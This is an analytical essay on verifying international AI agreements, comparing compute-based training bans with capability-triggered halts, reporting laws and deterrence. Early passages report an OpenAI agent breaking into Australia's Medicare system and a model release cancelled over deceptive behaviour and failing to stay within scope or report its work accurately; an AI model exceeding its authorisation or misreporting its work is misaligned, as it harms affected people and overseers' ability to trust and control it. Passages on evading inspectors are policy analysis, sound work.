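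Bot Mutiny also reports that OpenAI said it waited 29 days because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account. The company accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A developer with an alarming test result would have a similar reason to wait, since the result might be wrong. It would also have a stronger motive to delay, because reporting the result could stop its training.

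OpenAI emailed the notice to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first looked at it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email, or 92 days after the breach. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, such institutes would decide whether to halt training, so they would need an official channel for urgent reports, staffed at all hours.

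Albanese made the breach public on 23 September, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, a week before it told Australia about the breach. Outsiders judging whether that release was safe did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system.

OpenAI was much quicker. Within days of testing Astra, it reported that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A developer can therefore report an uncertain result promptly. But OpenAI did so voluntarily, and no outside body could have used the report to halt its training.

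### Capable models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public, and may never release it. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled in late September. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

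OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November instead. The company had paused training of its most capable models in September and, Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The cutoff should make another break-in like the Medicare one less likely, but it doesn't affect how soon anyone outside the company learns what the models can do.

The public knew about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had meant to sell it before cancelling the release. A model built only for internal work would have no planned release, so the public might not learn of it. The internal model that OpenAI used for mathematics shows how much public and private models can differ.

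On 1 September, CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best public model. At about the same time, OpenAI set a still more capable model to work on some of the hardest open problems in mathematics. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that this model's agents solved a famous problem about the flow of fluids in about 88 hours, finishing on 5 September. Im (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research*, quotes OpenAI describing this model as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI was therefore already using a better model than Astra when it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

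OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) disclosed this model's existence on 8 September. On 6 October, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had produced. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* added that the company was "working to responsibly release" the model. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described it as unreleased on 29 November, 89 days after OpenAI started the mathematics project. That suggests it is not GPT-6.2 Astra, which had come out 12 days earlier. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* describes another major result, announced on 26 October, from an unreleased OpenAI model. It is unclear whether this was the same model.

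Outsiders had less evidence about the model than they might infer from the number of manuscripts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and did not disclose its name or the prompts. According to Infobae, a computer could check the proofs of about 42% of the main results, and OpenAI withdrew three papers after experts found a significant error. Even if every proof were correct, outsiders would learn little about whether the model could break into a well-protected computer, the ability a cybersecurity trigger would measure.

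OpenAI had good reasons to publicise these results, since it was competing with Anthropic and wanted credit for solving famous problems. Under a triggered halt, a developer would have much less reason to announce such a large advance, because inspectors could respond by stopping its training.

The AI Safety Institutes would also need to know about internal models before their release, because some dangerous uses don't require a release. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its "first externally released model" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's framework, High means roughly that the model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI had been using GPT-6.2 Astra internally before the release, and the phrase "externally released" leaves open whether an unreleased model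 had reached High earlier. A model that speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside the company, so a trigger for this ability would have to apply from the first internal use.

### What the law requires developers to report

Officials may know about an unreleased model even if the public does not, because California already requires the largest developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

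| Rule | Training computation above | What developers report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Catastrophic risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and tells the state about in writing |
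| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | That the model exists | Two weeks |
| EU code of practice | 10^25 FLOP | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, so its deadline did not apply to any of the four break-ins. SB 53 requires quarterly summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU code is voluntary, but following it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act.

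Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach injured no one. The agent got past the website's barriers, but there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI. SB 53 therefore probably did not require OpenAI to report the breach within 15 days, or at all.

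The EU code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. If a treaty had applied that rule worldwide, OpenAI would have had to tell Australia by 17 August, 24 days before it did. Australia had no law of this kind. Information Age reports that the incident has given the government more reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

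The AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires a developer to notify officials about each large model even if nothing has gone wrong. The developer has two weeks to do so, starting when the model passes 10^25 FLOP, or earlier if the developer already knows that it will. Officials could therefore learn about a model before its training ends. But the Act regulates models that a company puts on the European market, and its preamble largely excludes models used purely for internal processes. A developer could argue that the Act does not cover a model used only for its own research.

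These laws would also miss some models that the agreements discussed earlier are meant to cover. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's and New York's. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit in the draft ban, would be below all three.

None of these rules requires a developer to report within days that a model has reached a dangerous capability. California's quarterly summaries come closest, but a developer could start and finish a month-long training run between two of them. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said in September that an internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems "in less than a month of training".

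### Whether the deadlines are fast enough for a trigger

The earlier worked example gave institutes one month to decide on a halt and enforce it. If that month also has to cover the wait for the developer's report, a 72-hour reporting deadline leaves 27 days and a 15-day deadline leaves about half the month. OpenAI is known to have waited 29 days, which would leave almost no time, and a quarterly report could arrive two months after the decision was due.

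If the institutes instead get their full month after the report arrives, training may continue longer, so the trigger has to be lower. In the worked example, a 15-day reporting delay would raise the safety margin from 3.4 to about 3.7, and an 83-day delay to 5.4.

Shorter deadlines would remove only part of a delay like the one in Australia, because each deadline begins when the developer discovers the incident. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare breach within 72 hours of documenting it, Australia would have waited 57 days instead of 83. With a 15-day deadline, it would have waited 69 days.

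A treaty could shorten the remaining delay by requiring developers to search the records of their internal models at fixed intervals. If OpenAI had searched its records every 30 days, found the Medicare breach at the next search and reported it within 72 hours, Australia would have known within 33 days. A 33-day delay in reporting a capability would raise the margin in the worked example to about 4.1. But OpenAI had to review billions of runs to find the breach, and it is uncertain whether a company could do that every month without missing much.

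## What bans and triggered halts each need to detect

A ban on large training runs would be less affected than a triggered halt by late reports of what a model can do, because inspectors would only need to know how much computation went into the model. A triggered halt depends on prompt reports and accurate tests until a model reaches the trigger. After that, inspectors have to stop further training everywhere, as they would under a ban.

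The table compares the draft ban with a triggered halt before and after its trigger. The figures for the ban assume 2025 training methods. Most of the figures for the halt come from the earlier worked example, in which capability doubles every four months and the safety margin is 3.4.

| | Ban at 10^24 FLOP | Triggered halt, before the trigger | The same halt, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest significant violation | A run above 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | A model that reaches 3.4 times the trigger before training stops | Further training that uses up the rest of the margin, perhaps 10^23 FLOP |
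| Detection probability needed | 90% | 99% for each of ten models near the trigger | 90% |
| Detection time | About six months at a hidden site with 10,000 chips | Three months, including the decision to halt | Seven hours at a site with 10,000 chips, three days with 1,000 |
| Effect of a false alarm | Inspectors search an innocent site and may learn its secrets | Legal training stops four months early if a test overrates a model twofold | A rival may decide that the halt has failed and resume training |
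| Weakest point of detection | Small or disguised data centres | Tests that underrate a model | Secret copies of models near the trigger |

The probabilities are illustrative, and the 90% goal is the same as in the chip-sampling calculations. Before the trigger, testers have to judge every advanced model correctly. If ten models are near the trigger, testers who are 99% reliable on each have a 90% chance of judging them all correctly. The 10^23 FLOP in the last column is the draft ban's limit for post-training, and nobody knows how much training a halted model would need to reach the danger point.

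### What makes a ban easier to verify

Inspectors can check a computation limit by counting chips and the hours they run. Daley considers a large training run a reasonably visible industrial event that can produce evidence before the model is finished. Any confirmed run above the limit is a breach, just as a single SS-20 missile would have been under the INF Treaty. Under a triggered halt, inspectors who find a large run still have to learn what the model can do.

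That may not be possible yet. MIRI writes that in 2026 AI capabilities are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, but that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress. If so, governments that prefer a triggered halt might need a temporary ban first.

Other companies besides OpenAI have safety rules that depend on capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules "if-then commitments". In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a model had passed a threshold, so OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra was not unusual. A treaty will sometimes halt training too early if testers' uncertainty is enough to trigger a halt, and too late if it requires proof.

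But counting chips is enough to enforce a ban only while training methods stay much the same. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including ways to find secret projects and to monitor organisations that do high-risk research. Inspectors who use these methods have to judge what researchers are working on, which is harder to see than a large data centre.

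### What a triggered halt can ignore

A triggered halt lets inspectors ignore small training runs as long as only large runs can produce a dangerous model. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP, a developer would have to run about 79,000 H100s for a year to train it. Inspectors could leave university laboratories alone, and companies could go on improving their models until one reached the trigger.

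Inspectors enforcing a ban at 10^24 FLOP can also ignore most small runs if they concentrate on significant violations. Under either agreement, they have to find runs large enough to produce a dangerous model, and the legal threshold doesn't change that size.

Under a triggered halt, a small run at a hidden site could take an advanced legal model past the trigger, so inspectors would have to protect or track every copy of the most advanced legal models as well as look for large new runs. A ban has the same problem with models that exceeded its limit before the ban began, but it doesn't let developers keep making better ones.

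### Building the monitoring in time

Once a model reaches the trigger, the parties need most of the monitoring that a ban requires. If they wait until then to start building it, they may have very little time. In the worked example, they have about seven months if the tests are accurate.

MIRI thinks inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in, but better equipment would take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that chips able to prove their location securely were at least two years away. A protective device fitted to existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. By comparison, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a company that built an advanced AI data centre in around four months.

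*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on equipment: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies, and could begin with relatively little preparation. If each layer had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, all six together would have an 88% chance, but the three that rely on people would have only a 66% chance. If the parties to an agreement waited until the trigger to develop the equipment, they might have to rely on those three layers alone.

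Waiting also gives governments time to hide chips. Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write the draft ban, warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips. Under a triggered halt, every government would know that a prohibition was coming. Scher and colleagues think governments probably don't run large secret AI facilities yet, but may build them as they recognise how much power AI could bring.

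Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. If the model were dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, because even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to prove that it had done so.

A trigger with a large enough safety margin is supposed to stop training before that point. But Barnett counts a model as dangerous if people could modify it to cause catastrophic harm or to help build a model that could. By that definition, a halted model might already be dangerous if a little more training could take it past the danger point. The margin therefore has to allow for errors in the tests and for what someone could do with a stolen or hidden copy.

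The parties could avoid much of the rush by tracking chips from the day they signed the agreement. Inspectors would then have to set up most of a ban's monitoring at the start, so the halt would lose much of its practical advantage. Developers could still train larger models until the halt was triggered, which may be the main reason for governments to prefer a halt to a ban.

### Limits of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP

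Suppose a training run of 10^24 FLOP could produce a dangerous model. A ban would have to prevent all such runs, and a triggered halt would have to find them and test the resulting models. Both would require inspectors to find hidden clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, which satellites would probably miss. The ban would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would not also have to test every legal model of that size. But neither agreement would be reliable unless inspectors controlled nearly all the chips.

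If danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, bans and triggered halts are both much easier to enforce. Satellites can probably find undisguised sites with 10,000 chips, and a site of that size would need almost eight years to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and suggest that a search for data centres may be effective above 50,000 chips. Even a site with 50,000 chips would need 19 months for that run, compared with 14 hours for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

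The limit also affects how many false alarms inspectors have to investigate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a test that looks for signs of training in a data centre's electricity use, with a false alarm rate of 1%. If inspectors applied it to all of the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, the frequency of the checks would make a large difference:

- **At 10^24 FLOP**, a site with 10,000 chips can finish a run in under three days. Checks every three days would produce about 400 to 1,600 false alarms a year and might still come too late.
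- **At 10^27 FLOP**, even a site with 100,000 chips needs more than nine months. Two checks a year would produce 7 to 27 false alarms.

The test's designers set its false alarm rate using simulated power records. Inspectors would have to set it from real ones, so the true rate could be higher.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre proposes a ban at 10^27 FLOP that counts the computation used for a larger model toward the total for any smaller model trained on its answers. This prevents developers from presenting a copy of a powerful model as the product of a small run, but it doesn't show that 10^27 FLOP is a safe limit.

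The case for a triggered halt is stronger at this scale if its tests are accurate to within the safety margin. It could stop a dangerous model trained with 10^26 FLOP, which a ban at 10^27 would permit. Governments could also combine the two by testing the capabilities of large models and setting an absolute limit in case the tests fail.

The easier case won't last, though. If methods improve threefold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in a little over six years. At 50% a year, the rate that Rahman assumes under the draft ban, the same reduction would take 17 years. A triggered halt lets research continue until the trigger, so it would probably reach the difficult case sooner than a ban would.

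### How much verification is enough

Adelman's demand that the United States detect every violation would rule out both agreements. A violator could break the draft ban with two unregistered clusters of 16 chips, and no known method can reliably find clusters that small. Nitze's standard, timely detection of significant violations, is easier to meet, but the parties would have to agree on which violations are significant.

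Scher and Thiergart propose a standard based on delay. They assume governments might spend billions of dollars evading inspection, so they want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude more costly, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times longer. They add that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

One way to meet this standard is to keep a violator to 1% of the chips it would otherwise use. If a country would normally use 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to keep its hidden stock below 1,000:

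| Run size | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 1,000 chips | Chance of discovery at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 29 days | Under 1% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 79 years | Over 99.9% |

The hundredfold delay makes little difference for the smaller run, because 29 days is still too short for inspectors to find the site and respond, but it gives them more than enough time for the larger run. The standard therefore needs a minimum time as well as a ratio.

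The 79-year figure is also misleading, because a violator could wait for better methods before starting. With 1,000 chips, it could train an equally capable model in about 11 years, including the wait, if methods improved by 50% a year, or in about five years if they improved threefold a year.

Rahman estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs only about three times as much when a violator spreads it across small sites with ordinary internet connections. Forcing a violator to scatter its chips would therefore not be enough to raise the cost a hundredfold. To do that, inspectors would need to deny it most of the chips.

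### Deterrence with imperfect detection

Inspectors don't have to catch every violator if the risk of discovery is enough to put governments off. Suppose a government thinks a secret AI project would bring it an advantage worth $10 billion. If inspectors discovered the project in time, the government would gain nothing and lose $30 billion through sanctions, lost trade and damaged trust. With a 30% chance of discovery:

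expected gain = 0.7 × $10 billion = $7 billion

expected loss = 0.3 × $30 billion = $9 billion

The government should expect to lose $2 billion by cheating, even though it would probably get away with it. For a government that weighs gains and losses in this way, the detection probability needed to deter cheating is:

required probability = gain / (gain + loss)

In this example, the chance of discovery needed to deter a violation is 25%. If success were worth $1 trillion and the penalty stayed the same, it would be 97%. With a $1 trillion gain and a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $2.3 trillion to deter the violation.

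A decisive advantage also weakens the penalty for a violation. Finke considers an agreement in which countries cannot switch off each other's AI chips, and expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. But a good reputation is especially valuable to a country that gains from trade, and Finke is unsure whether a country with advanced AI would gain much from trading with countries without it. If a successful violator could dominate its rivals, it would have little reason to fear sanctions afterwards, so only the risk of discovery before the project succeeded would deter it.

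This assumes that the government expects to control what it builds. If it believed that a superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its own citizens, it would have reason to comply even without inspections. Scher and Thiergart explain that governments might see it differently because the developer would receive most of the benefits, while all of humanity would bear the risk. A government that thought the risk was low could still decide to cheat.

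### Demands for certainty and fears of spying

These calculations can show what a given level of detection would achieve, but not how much risk a government should accept. Daley argues that adequate verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence limits the plausible choices, and political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk they can tolerate, as they did in 1963 when they argued over whether to allow three or seven inspections.

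He also describes how a demand for more certainty can make agreement harder. To show that it is obeying a computation limit, a country might have to reveal how its chips are connected, how heavily it uses them and what its data centres are doing. A rival could use this information to learn which sites do military work, or how quickly the country could expand its computing in a crisis. If the country then shares less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

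Better technology doesn't necessarily solve this, because AI systems that help inspectors find an illegal run could also infer secrets from records that seem harmless. A series of reports on total chip use, for instance, might reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments. The inspected country also has to worry about what future AI systems could learn from data its rival has stored.

Daley wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and to let the inspected country check what information has left its data centres. He admits that it is still conjecture that this can work against a hostile state. He also recommends that the parties test monitoring methods together and agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach. Scientists from several countries did similar joint work for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which would be far too slow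 for AI.

His example is an agreement to declare and monitor large training runs, but the same problem would affect a ban or a triggered halt. A ban with a low limit would bring inspectors into more buildings. A triggered halt would require fewer inspections at first, but testers would learn what a country's best model can do, which may be the secret its government most wants to keep. Secure testing could hide the model's weights and the details of how it works, but the score would still have to reveal something about the model's abilities to trigger a halt.

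The argument assumes that both countries want some warning of what the other is doing. Daley thinks a country has no incentive to accept monitoring if it believes its lead will bring a lasting and decisive advantage. Better inspection technology can't create that incentive.

### Whether verification has grown with danger

One might expect governments to have accepted the most intrusive inspections for the most dangerous weapons. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this with 31 arms control agreements from a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They gave each a score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

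- how many verification mechanisms it has
- how much access inspectors get
- whether inspections are automatic, or a party can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life they cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether it provides for national technical means, such as satellites

The first four features count for more in the score. On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions:

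| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I, on long-range nuclear weapons | 58.7 |
| New START, its later successor | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty, on surveillance flights | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.4 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Washington and Moscow could agree to thorough inspections because they had similar reasons to demand them and similar means of carrying them out. Agreements among many countries had weaker verification even when the weapons were equally dangerous. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, although they would need to see themselves as roughly equal.

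The Biological Weapons Convention also scores low for a technical reason. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Missile silos are much easier to recognise. A large cluster of AI chips is about as conspicuous as a missile base, but the same chips can do legal or illegal work, so an AI agreement would share some of the difficulties of both biological weapons and missile agreements.

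Wan and colleagues expect governments to accept reporting rules and inspections triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to AI models and training data. These measures would suit the early stage of a triggered halt better than they would suit a strict ban. But after the trigger, inspectors would need the kind of access that governments are least willing to give.

The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and its results depend partly on how the researchers weighted the six features. The score also measures what a treaty allows inspectors to do, not what they are likely to find. The INF Treaty has the third-highest score listed here, yet its inspectors missed 72 undeclared missiles in Eastern Europe.
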